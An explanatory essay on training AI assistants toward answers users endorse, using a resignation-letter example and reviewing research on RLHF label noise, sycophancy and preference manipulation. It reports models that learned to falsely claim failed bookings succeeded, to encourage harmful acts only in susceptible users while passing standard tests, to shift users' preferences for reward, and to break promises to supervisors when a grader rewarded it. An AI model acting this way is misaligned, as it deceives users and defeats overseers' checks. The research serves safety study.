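Questions help only if the assistant asks about the right things and uses the answers well. *Personalized Reasoning* (2025) introduced PrefDisco, a test that turns standard benchmark problems into conversations with simulated users. Each user cares about a few features of the answer, which the model has to discover by asking. Across 21 models and ten tasks, 29% of personalised answers suited the user worse than a generic answer would have. The generic answers didn't serve individual users well either.

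The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A more lasting limitation is that the simulated users had fixed preferences for the model to find. A real person who has just agreed to resign may have no settled preference, so even a model that scored perfectly on PrefDisco could mistake an answer the person made up on the spot for a preference they already had.

People can nevertheless appreciate being asked questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Google researchers ran four studies in which 163 people in total consulted AI about their own health questions. Participants valued questions that drew out details they hadn't thought to mention, even when the questions delayed the answer by several turns. The researchers then built an assistant that asked for such details early. In a randomised comparison, people who didn't know which assistant they were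 using rated it more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their concerns than an ordinary assistant.

Those are ratings of a conversation, so they don't show whether people later stood by what they did with the advice. Health questions also favour this approach because many of the missing details are facts. Someone with a rash usually knows when it appeared and whether they have changed their soap. For someone thinking of resigning, the comparable facts are their notice period, savings and other job offers. An assistant can ask about these with little risk of prompting an answer the person didn't already have.

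Questions about what the user wants are riskier, because the wording can change the answer, as it did with the two road safety programmes. Asking how many months the user could live on their savings draws their attention to security, while asking how long they have been unhappy draws it to the reasons for leaving. Both questions are reasonable, but the user's final answer might depend on which came first. Starting with an open question, such as "What would you most like to change?", gives the user more say in what to discuss. If the decision is important, the assistant can then ask about both savings and unhappiness and check whether the user's answer changes.

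### The charge of paternalism

Critics can object to even the gentlest forms of this approach. They can argue that a user who types "send it tonight" is making a decision, not submitting evidence about their preferences for a machine to assess, and that the right to run one's own life includes the right to resign in anger. A secretary who held back a letter because the boss seemed upset would be making the boss's decision, even if the secretary correctly predicted that the boss would regret the letter.

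The assistant also knows very little about the user's situation. It has seen one evening's messages and perhaps a few notes, while the user has spent three years in that office and has seen things they would never tell a chatbot. A request that looks impulsive may be the last step in a long decision. The assistant is also likely to doubt the wrong people. It will tend to question a user who swears and misspells words more than one who calmly describes a worse plan. And if it questions people who want to leave a job, it will still rarely question people who plan to stay, though staying in a bad job can do just as much harm.

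The objection becomes political when one company sets the same policy for millions of people. A friend who tells someone to sleep on it before resigning influences one person's decision. If a developer trained its assistant to give everyone the same advice, and even a few per cent changed their minds, it would affect who works where across whole industries, and nobody outside the company would have agreed to it. Employers could exploit this too. Askell and colleagues want Claude to follow unexplained instructions from the businesses that deploy it if there is plausibly a legitimate reason and little potential for harm. An instruction to encourage staff to speak to their manager before resigning might well qualify. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) raises the related concern that OpenAI would end up ruling on moral questions very broadly if its models judged for themselves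 which instructions deserved to be followed.

One reply is that most of the six responses leave the decision with the user. An assistant that mentions the notice period and then sends the letter hasn't overruled the user, and Askell and colleagues insist that withholding help has real downsides too. This reply is convincing for a single conversation but less convincing across a population, since the retirement plans showed that a little extra paperwork can change what many people do. If a developer claims that its assistant's question prevents many bad resignations, it can't also claim that the question is too slight to interfere with anyone.

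Another reply is that the objection assumes the request was the user's own idea. If the assistant proposed resigning, mentioned no other options and received a one-word answer, acting on that answer at once doesn't clearly respect the user's judgment, because the user has hardly exercised it. Mentioning the other options gives them a chance to. But this reply justifies correcting only the assistant's own influence. If a friend or an advertisement suggested resigning, the assistant has no special duty to counteract that influence, and it usually couldn't detect it.

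Users could also decide for themselves when they want to be questioned. Someone who knows they act rashly at night could tell the assistant to ask twice before sending anything to their employer after ten o'clock. Any delay would come from the user's own instruction. But the same user might write at midnight, "Forget that rule and send it." If the assistant obeys, the rule gave little protection, and if it refuses, it sides with an earlier self against the present one, like the wife of Parfit's young nobleman. A user could settle this beforehand by specifying that changes to the rule take effect only the next morning. Most people will never write such a rule, so the developer's default will apply to them.

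Developers can reduce their own power by requiring confirmation for certain types of action instead of certain types of life choice. ChatGPT Wallet requires the same approval for a sweater as for a hotel. Similarly, an assistant could show the recipient and full text of any email before sending it outside a list the user has approved, whether the email is a resignation or a complaint about parking. The developer would then not choose which decisions deserve a second look, and anyone could check that the rule applied equally. However, such a rule can't give extra help to someone who is exhausted, and if it applies to too many emails, people will stop reading what they approve.

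The assistant should send the letter if the idea was the user's own, they know about the notice and the bonus, and they still want it sent after hearing the concern once. None of these replies gives the assistant a reason to hold back in that case, even if it has good grounds to predict that the user will regret the letter by Friday.

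## How training on immediate feedback rewards the wrong thing

An assistant that offers a resignation letter to everyone who complains about work probably learned to do this in training. In RLHF, that training depends on *labels*, which are people's choices between replies. Labels can mislead the reward model in three ways. They can be noisy, so that the same person might choose differently tomorrow. They can come too early, before anyone knows how the advice turned out. And the assistant may be able to change them by changing what the person wants. Collecting more labels can reduce noise, but it doesn't help with labels that come too early. Waiting longer before asking for a label can help with that, but it gives the assistant more time to influence the answer.

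### What the reward formula assumes

The formula that gives a reply with a one-point lead about a 73% chance of being preferred is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952. In a shorter form, with r for a reply's score, the chance that a person prefers A to B is

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Only the gap between the scores matters. To train the reward model, developers take a conversation x, the reply y₁ that the rater chose and the reply y₂ that the rater rejected, and adjust the scores to reduce the *loss*

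−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two replies score the same, 0.31 when the chosen reply scores one point higher, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Training on each label therefore raises the chosen reply's score and lowers the rejected reply's.

Under this model, a choice is a noisy reading of a fixed preference, just as a bathroom scale can give slightly different readings when your weight hasn't changed. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu points out that developers who collect only one label per pair also assume that other raters, wordings and settings would reveal the same preference. This assumption, procedure invariance, failed in the experiments with bets.

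The scores can't show whether the assumption holds. Suppose 73% of labels favour the reply that offers a resignation letter. Every rater might mildly prefer it, or 73% might feel strongly that it is right and the rest that it is wrong. Or most might have no view and pick it because it sounds more helpful. In each case, that reply scores one point higher.

### Noisy labels

Wu tested how well raters know their own choices. Fifty people each picked the better AI reply in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the reply they had rejected on the next page, told them they had picked it, and asked them to explain why. The method follows earlier choice blindness experiments with photographs.

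The raters objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 raters missed all four of theirs. One rater chose a sensible reply about why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the other reply as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet. However, about a third of the explanations matched the reply the rater had originally picked, so many people had kept some memory of their choice.

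These results are weaker evidence against RLHF than they first appear. The sample was small, and raters saw only one reply while they wrote their explanation. More importantly, the swap came after the choice, so a rater who picked the better reply and then missed the swap still provided a good label. A more direct sign of noise is that Wu's raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%, though even that could reflect real differences of opinion.

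Developers could replace human raters with AI judges, but Wu found that these judges often abandon their choices under pressure. When Wu calmly told fifteen language models that they had chosen the reply they had rejected, nine almost always corrected the mistake, and the rest accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu instead said that the rejected reply was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time. Newer models may switch less often.

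Wu then measured how the number of bad labels affects a reward model, by flipping some of the 160,800 labels in a public dataset and training reward models of two sizes on the result. The strength of the reward signal, which is the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies, halved when Wu flipped 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Developers usually check accuracy instead, which is how often the chosen reply gets the higher score. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30% flipped.

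Some arithmetic shows how the gap can shrink while accuracy holds up. Suppose 80% of raters prefer reply A to reply B. The score gap that fits this is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If someone flips 30% of the labels at random, the share favouring A becomes

(0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 62%,

and the gap falls to log(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. The reward model still ranks A first, so its accuracy is the same, but it has lost almost two-thirds of the signal.

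Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. When half the labels had been flipped, the chosen replies scored no better than random ones on a reward model trained on the intact labels. Yet the damaged model's own scores for its picks kept rising as the number of replies grew, so a developer watching those scores would have thought the replies were steadily improving.

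The damage also depended on which labels Wu flipped. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is a problem if people's labels are least stable on close calls, which seems likely, since the man in the 1951 gambling study wavered only over middling prizes. But Wu's own evidence for this comes from the AI judges, which accepted a false account of their choice more readily when their preference was weak. In the original experiments with faces, people missed swaps about as often whether or not the two faces looked alike.

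Production reward models are much larger than the two Wu trained, and may tolerate more noise, as the larger of those two did. But random flips tend to cancel out as developers collect more labels, and real errors may not. If most raters favour whichever reply sounds more confident, a million labels will repeat the same mistake. Even large errors can go unnoticed. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that had picked the wrong reply in nearly half of all examples. People found it months after the dataset's release, and only by inspecting the data by hand.

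### Labels that come too early

Feedback labels can be consistent and still be collected too early. If a thousand users accepted a draft resignation letter after a bad day, and all gave it a thumbs up that evening, the labels would agree perfectly but contain no information about the months that followed.

This problem appeared publicly in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

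OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that the thumbs data and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

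Made-up numbers show how a useful signal can do this. Suppose a flattering reply scores one point lower than an honest reply on the main signal and two points higher on thumbs. With 80% of the weight on the main signal, flattery loses:

(0.8 × −1) + (0.2 × 2) = −0.4

With 60% of the weight on the main signal, it wins:

(0.6 × −1) + (0.4 × 2) = +0.2

Flattery can spread even if the assistant isn't aiming at approval. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a small simulation in which a trait that had no effect on the reward still became more common because it tended to accompany rewarded actions.

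OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. None of them checked specifically for sycophancy, and the general tests looked good. The few users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but OpenAI judged their reaction partly by thumbs up and thumbs down, so this check had the same weakness as the training. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to block future releases over problems of this kind even when user tests look good.

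OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the week of the rollback, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither account shows how much of the flattery came from thumbs data, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Still, the explanation fits the evidence from Claude.ai, where users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their judgment.

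Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied such ratings in isolation by training small language models on thumbs up and thumbs down from other language models that played the users. In one setting, a user asked the assistant to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error, and within a few rounds of training it learned to report that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller would give the thumbs up long before finding out at the airport that there was no booking.

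Sometimes the assistant tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A later rating wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because a user who decided to stay home might still be happy with that decision.

### Labels the assistant can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalized this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the standard model of a system that learns from rewards, a *Markov decision process*. The model has a set of situations S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how likely each action is to lead to each new situation, and a reward R for each step. The system looks for a *policy*, or way of choosing actions, that earns the most total reward.

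Carroll and colleagues add a set Θ of *cognitive states*. A cognitive state θ includes everything about a person that affects how they judge the system's actions, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The result is a *Dynamic Reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

The rule T now also gives the probability of each new cognitive state, so an action can change the person as well as the situation. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, because the same person can judge the same event differently at different times. The definition does not specify which cognitive state's judgment should count.

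In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his original state. Bob scores each step differently depending on his state.

| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the original Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Score from Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

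Suppose the system scores each step by Bob's view when the step begins. Systems that recommend content and try to maximise clicks over time work in roughly this way. Starting with the original Bob, five steps give these totals:

always show conspiracy theories: −100 + (4 × 100) = +300

always do nothing: 5 × 10 = +50

The original Bob objects once, and after that only the conspiracy theorist he has become gives scores. Over two steps, influencing Bob would score 0 and doing nothing would score 20, so the system would leave him alone. Over three steps, influencing him would score 100 and doing nothing would score 30, so the system would influence him.

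Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences fixes this problem only if the developers learned those preferences before anything influenced them. In that case, five steps of conspiracy theories score −500, doing nothing scores +50, and the system leaves Bob alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when they asked, showing him the theories scores +500 and doing nothing scores −500. If Bob then came to doubt the theories by chance, he would give the next one −100, but the system would still count it as +100 and draw him back in.

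Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again every month might not get him out of it, because he would give the same answers for as long as the system kept him in the same state. In the same way, an assistant that learned a user's preferences during an awful week at work could keep encouraging them to quit long after the trouble had passed.

Following a person's initial preferences can also lead them into a situation they come to hate. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even an unhappy one, so an assistant that follows his initial preferences should push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he dislikes it and scores every step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have approved.

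### Eight ways to choose whose judgment counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could pursue when a person's preferences may change.

| Objective | How it scores the system | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's view at each step | It can pay to change the person early and collect approval later, as with Bob |
| Final reward | By the person's view at the end | The system can use any influence that leaves the person approving, even within a single step |
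| Initial reward | By the person's view at the start | It can lock in old preferences, or make someone like Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | By the views the person would have developed without the system | It rules out helping people improve on those views, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | By the person's view at each step, but the system must leave the course of their views unchanged | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
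| Myopic reward | By the person's current view, ignoring all later steps | It still favours influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the developers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still change the person for the worse |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person must rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing, and no other such policy may be better for one version without being worse for another | When the versions disagree strongly, only doing nothing qualifies |

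They consider standard RLHF similar to both final reward and myopic reward. It resembles final reward because the rater judges a reply after reading it, when it may already have changed the rater's mind. On this view, flattery, an authoritative tone and hidden errors are all ways of persuading the rater. RLHF is also myopic if it rewards each reply without regard to later ones.

Optimizing for longer-term results helps with some of these problems and worsens others. Clickbait gets clicks now but reduces trust in the site, so a system that considers the following weeks has a reason to avoid it. But the system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist did so because it considered more than two steps. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could therefore discourage advice that people soon regret, but it could also reward an assistant for making people easier to satisfy.

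Someone has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable, because no formula can decide that from the scores alone. Carroll and colleagues imagine Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, but once she has some energy, she is glad of the nudges. The paper gives Diana the same scores as Bob, with −100 for the unwelcome nudge and +100 for each welcome one. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but any rule based only on the scores has to treat the two cases alike.

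A critic could reply that if Bob's scores are right, turning him into a conspiracy theorist is best for him, and sounds bad only because the example involves conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues answer that adding up the scores assumes that 100 points from one version of Bob equal 100 points from another, which philosophers dispute. If the original Bob knew how the system added up scores, he could also exaggerate his objection to outweigh the conspiracy theorist's approval, and the conspiracy theorist could exaggerate his approval in return. Reward learning is unlikely to settle which scores are right, because the Bradley-Terry model of how people give feedback is, in Carroll and colleagues' words, "clearly wrong".

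A harder problem for their own approach is defining inaction, because ParetoUD and several of their definitions compare the system with an inactive one. Inaction is clear enough for a trainer that sends unprompted nudges, but much less clear for an assistant whose user has just asked whether to resign, since silence or a vague answer could also influence the decision.

### Singling out susceptible users

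Williams and colleagues tested whether a language model would discover, on its own, incentives like those written into the example of Bob's system. In a therapy-based setting, simulated users told the assistant they felt tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Some gave a thumbs up when the assistant encouraged them, and it learned to give that encouragement.

The assistant learned this even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. It encouraged those users and gave sensible advice to nearly everyone else. It could tell them apart by cues in their background, even when the description didn't call them gullible. A developer who read a random sample of its conversations would therefore find very little wrong.

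Feedback from paid raters is somewhat safer in this respect, because the assistant usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge a particular reply and so can learn only what wins approval from raters in general. But users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and the assistant can use the same details that help it give personal advice to identify who is easy to please.

Williams and colleagues found no reliable remedy. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but sometimes the assistant learned subtler misbehaviour in place of the obvious kind. In the booking setting, it stopped lying about the error and talked users out of their plans instead.

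Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no increase after this training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model's scores were the same as before the training. The safety examples improved some test scores but didn't stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, so a developer relying on these tests might have thought the problem was solved.

These were small models from 2024, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. In another setting, where users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, those who went ahead always had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The eight-week test of covert persuasion suggests that real users may also be harder to sway. But the assistant in the therapy setting didn't have to change anyone's mind, because these users already wanted encouragement.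 The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but it doesn't show how many there are.

### Siding with the grader

A model can learn to give answers that score well without having any concept of a scorer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether training can also teach a model to act on its beliefs about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one long training run, before any safety training.

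Good behaviour alone can't answer this question. If the grader and the users want the same thing, a model that serves one will look exactly like a model that serves the other. The researchers therefore made the two disagree. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. If G is the grader, D is the rival authority and f is a style, the test compares how often each copy uses that style:

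rate of f when G prefers it and D doesn't − rate of f when D prefers it and G doesn't

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. For their main results, the researchers put the rates on a scale that still shows changes close to 0% or 100%. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other authorities, the results changed much less during training. This makes it unlikely that later versions had simply become more responsive to anything they read.

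The researchers also tested a higher-stakes choice than the one about quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
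| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents always gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference to the grader's, so the late version usually broke its promise even when it had learned that the company wanted honesty. It broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it behave much better, but apparently because of what it expected the grader to reward.

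This evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the grader in the documents scored code automatically. It therefore doesn't show that ordinary chatbots keep track of what earns a thumbs up. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to vary between settings, and they chose programming partly because companies train models on it heavily.

If the same thing happened in conversation, better labels might not be enough. An assistant could learn to ask whether a user really wants to resign when it expects a grader to reward the question, and to send the resignation letter without asking when it doesn't.

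## Training signals that could track endorsement

A developer who wants an assistant to stop offering resignation letters to everyone who has had a bad day has to change what training rewards. The developer could count only the ratings that people would repeat, collect ratings after the consequences are known, or have people reflect before they rate. Training could also penalise the assistant for changing what people want, or teach it written principles. Each approach has some research behind it, though much of it comes from simulations. An assistant could also find a way around each one.

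### Ratings that people repeat

Ghafouri and colleagues propose testing raters before trusting their ratings. A developer shows a rater the same reply on another day, the same question in different words, or the same two replies in the opposite order. The rater's score on each test is the share of items they answer the same way both times. A rater who chose between two replies at random would score about 50%. Another test checks whether a rater's answers to different questions about the same value fit together.

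Each kind of failure suggests a different problem with the rating.

| Kind of answer | Typical sign | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rating swings from one day to another, on a reply that gives little reason for a view | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rating changes with the wording | Ask in a better way, and interpret the answer cautiously |
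| Measurement artifact (an error due to the task) | The rater gives a decent score to a reply that is plainly broken | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rating stays much the same | Train on it |

In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, the researchers found 44 cases in which one person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello", a greeting and an offer of help. The researchers classed 25 of these cases as non-attitudes and another 14 as constructed preferences, including scores of 87 and 54 for a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Because the 44 cases include only inconsistent ratings, they don't show how common each kind of answer is among ratings in general.

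A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful various prompts are. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, because inconsistent raters were also more lenient. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the other half, and collecting more ratings would not remove that difference.

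The flips don't show which verdicts were right. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore make the panel stricter without improving its judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether screened ratings produce better reward models.

Screening requires extra ratings, although a developer could repeat only a small sample of items. It can also throw away weak but real preferences. Suppose a rater slightly prefers one reply and picks it 75% of the time. The chance that they give the same answer twice is

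(0.75 × 0.75) + (0.25 × 0.25) = 62.5%.

With only 20 repeated items, that rater is hard to tell from one with no preference, who would score about 50%. Weighting raters by their reliability, which Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest, would lose less information than a strict cut-off.

A person may give a stable rating that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Many smokers want a cigarette every morning and wish they didn't. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will reliably prefer comforting replies, and a consistency test won't reveal the misunderstanding. If a developer applied the consistency screen to ordinary users, flattery would pass if it pleased the same person each time. An assistant that talked people into firm opinions would make their ratings more stable, so those ratings would count for more.

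### Ratings given in hindsight

Someone who rates shopping advice before the product arrives has to predict whether it will suit them, and the assistant has just supplied most of the information for that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore distinguish two ways to value a conversation:

foresight value = the average benefit over the outcomes the user now expects

hindsight value = the average benefit over the outcomes that a separate model of the world predicts

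Training on foresight value rewards an assistant for raising the user's expectations. *Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, or RLHS, aims at hindsight value instead. A simulated user talks to the assistant and makes a decision. A language model, serving as the world model, predicts what happens next, and a rater who knows the predicted outcome judges the conversation. The developer then trains the assistant on these judgments in the usual way. The developer can withhold the conversation from the world model to keep the assistant from influencing the predicted outcome.

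The researchers tested RLHS mainly in a simulated shop, where only the assistant could see the features of the three products. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the feature the customer needed scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so spending $500 when the cheapest cost $400 scored 0.8. As a small Llama model trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their actual benefit fell below zero. In one case, the model told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the products were 8K, when none were. A model trained on hindsight ratings told the customer that none were.

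The raters during training were language models, but 200 people then tried the finished assistants.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning how the decision turned out (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

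People rated the two assistants almost equally at first, so a developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to choose the more honest one.

This is good evidence that hindsight exposes false claims. However, the researchers assigned participants their needs, so nobody could change their mind about what they wanted. Whether a resignation turns out well depends partly on how much the user comes to value free time over a salary. The rater in RLHS also still knows what the assistant said, so an assistant that changed the rater's priorities could win approval in hindsight too. This is the weakness of scoring a system by the person's final view.

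Hindsight also shows people only the results of the choice they made. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't learn that they had passed over a suitable television. A user whom an assistant persuades to stay in a bad job will never find out how they would have fared elsewhere.

Liang and colleagues argue that the world model doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive to deceive, because nothing the assistant tells the user can change the predicted outcome. But the assistant can still learn which decisions lead to good outcomes in the world model. If the model predicts that nearly everyone who resigns will find a better job within weeks, advice to resign will earn good ratings whether or not it is sound. Predicting someone's next six months requires knowledge of their savings, trade and temperament, which makes it harder than checking whether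 a television has a feature. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, more complicated chains of consequences will need better simulations. Even for the simpler tasks they tested, they collected 11,000 comparisons for each task and used a model about ten times the size of the assistants to simulate the users and the world.

### Waiting for the real consequences

Instead of using a simulator, a developer could ask users a month later whether they stand by what they did. The answers would arrive slowly, perhaps after the developer had replaced the model. The developer would also have to keep records of users' private decisions to ask about them.

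Missing answers are a bigger problem. Suppose 100 users have resigned, of whom 60 are glad and 40 regret it. If 30% of the glad users reply but only 10% of the others do, because many of them have stopped using the assistant, the developer receives 18 favourable answers and 4 unfavourable ones. Approval appears to be 82% but is actually 60%. Training on these answers would reward the assistant for losing unhappy users and for spending the month telling the rest that they were brave to resign.

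Return visits provide a delayed signal without a questionnaire. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, start from the model of an impulsive and a deliberate self that Kleinberg and his co-authors applied to social media. They assume that moreish content draws people back for a short time, while content of real value draws them back for much longer. In their model, the rate at which a user returns at time t is

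λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))],

where the sum covers every earlier visit, at times t′. The user's basic rate of visiting is μ. An earlier visit directly triggers α₁ extra visits because it was moreish and α₂ because it was valuable. The numbers β₁ and β₂ set how quickly these effects fade, and β₁ is larger.

Suppose α₁ and α₂ are both 0.4, β₁ is 1 per day and β₂ is 0.1 per day. Immediately after a visit, moreishness adds 0.4 visits a day and value adds 0.04. A week later, moreishness adds only 0.0004 and value still adds 0.02. Both effects eventually produce the same number of extra visits, but their timing differs. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a developer can use this difference to estimate the two effects separately. In their experiments, recommendations based on estimated value served users much better than those based on engagement.

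Those experiments used artificial data that followed the model's assumptions. The model leaves out long-term addiction, in which people may keep returning regardless of their experience. This is a serious gap for chatbots, since 23% of participants in the month-long companionship trial came to like the chatbot less and want it more. A developer who treated users' continued return as a sign of value could reward a chatbot for producing that pattern.

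Return visits are also a better sign of endorsement for a video feed than for advice on a rare decision. A user who is happy they resigned has no reason to ask the assistant about resigning again, while a user in a dispute over their notice period might come back every day.

### Reflection before rating

Developers could also improve the rating itself by helping people work out what they think before they rate. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tried this with a simple computer game in which agents gather apples from orchards owned by different agents. Each participant had to teach a system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour.

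A participant looked at a few examples and explained why each was or wasn't respectful. A language model then guessed which features the participant was relying on, such as whether an agent stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others to consider. The participant responded to these guesses and could revise their definition. The system then asked about the example it was least sure how to classify. Finally, a language model used the whole conversation to judge new examples as that participant would, acting as a personal reward model.

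The 21 participants also labelled 50 examples. The system matched their labels with 68% accuracy, adjusted so that respectful and disrespectful cases counted equally. A version without the reflective questions reached 59%. In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would hurt someone. The system scored 65% with the reflective questions and 53% without them.

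The conversations took an average of 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second, and they were not always worth that time. In the car study, a small neural network trained on 30 plain labels from one person reached 79%, and participants worked fast enough to give 30 labels in about seven minutes. In the apple game, where people disagreed more about the answers, the same approach reached only 59%. Reflection therefore seems most useful when a value means different things to different people and the developer has few examples from each.

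The guiding model may also have influenced what people believed. Five of the 21 participants in the apple study reconsidered their definition of respect because of the system's guesses or suggestions. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit of reflection, and it may be one. But participants labelled the 50 examples after the conversation, so the system could have become more accurate partly by moving people towards its own description of them. Its score can't be used to separate this effect from success at uncovering definitions people already held.

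A researcher could separate these possibilities by randomly giving people different suggestions and having them label examples a week later. If their labels depended on which suggestions they had received, the conversation would have created part of the preference it was meant to find.

Guiding raters' reflection could bias an assistant's training. Asking raters to think about financial security before they judge a reply to an unhappy employee will produce a more cautious assistant than asking them to think about years wasted in bad jobs. An assistant that guided its own raters could raise whichever considerations made its replies look good, so a separate system should guide them, using a list that covers both sides.

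### Penalties for changing what people want

Another approach keeps the ratings and penalises the system for influencing people. Two years before the paper that compared eight possible objectives, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed a penalty for systems that choose what appears in a feed. They score each item three times, using the user's current preferences, the preferences the user started with, and those the user would have developed with a feed of random items. The system then maximises

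r(u_now) + ν₁ r(u_start) + ν₂ r(u_random),

where r is the value of the item under each set of preferences, and ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the two comparisons count. An item that appeals only to the person the system has created gets one good score and two poor ones.

A developer can't observe people's preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues train a model on records of what people saw and chose. They use it to predict how people's preferences would change under a feed nobody has tried yet.

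The test used simulated users whose behaviour became more predictable when their tastes moved in certain directions, which gave the system an incentive to shift those tastes. With the three scores weighted equally, a system that planned ahead got these results over ten steps.

| Preferences used to score the items | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The user's current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
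| The user's starting preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after a random feed | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the system led users to content that had no value by their original standards. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by almost 30%. The paper describes the loss as slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

These results assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers trained the system on their learned model of users, the penalty worked nearly as well. But the learned model overestimated the unpenalised system's total, putting it at 8.9 when the true total was 6.3. The penalty covers only the influence the model of users can predict, so a system could learn to influence people in ways the model doesn't predict.

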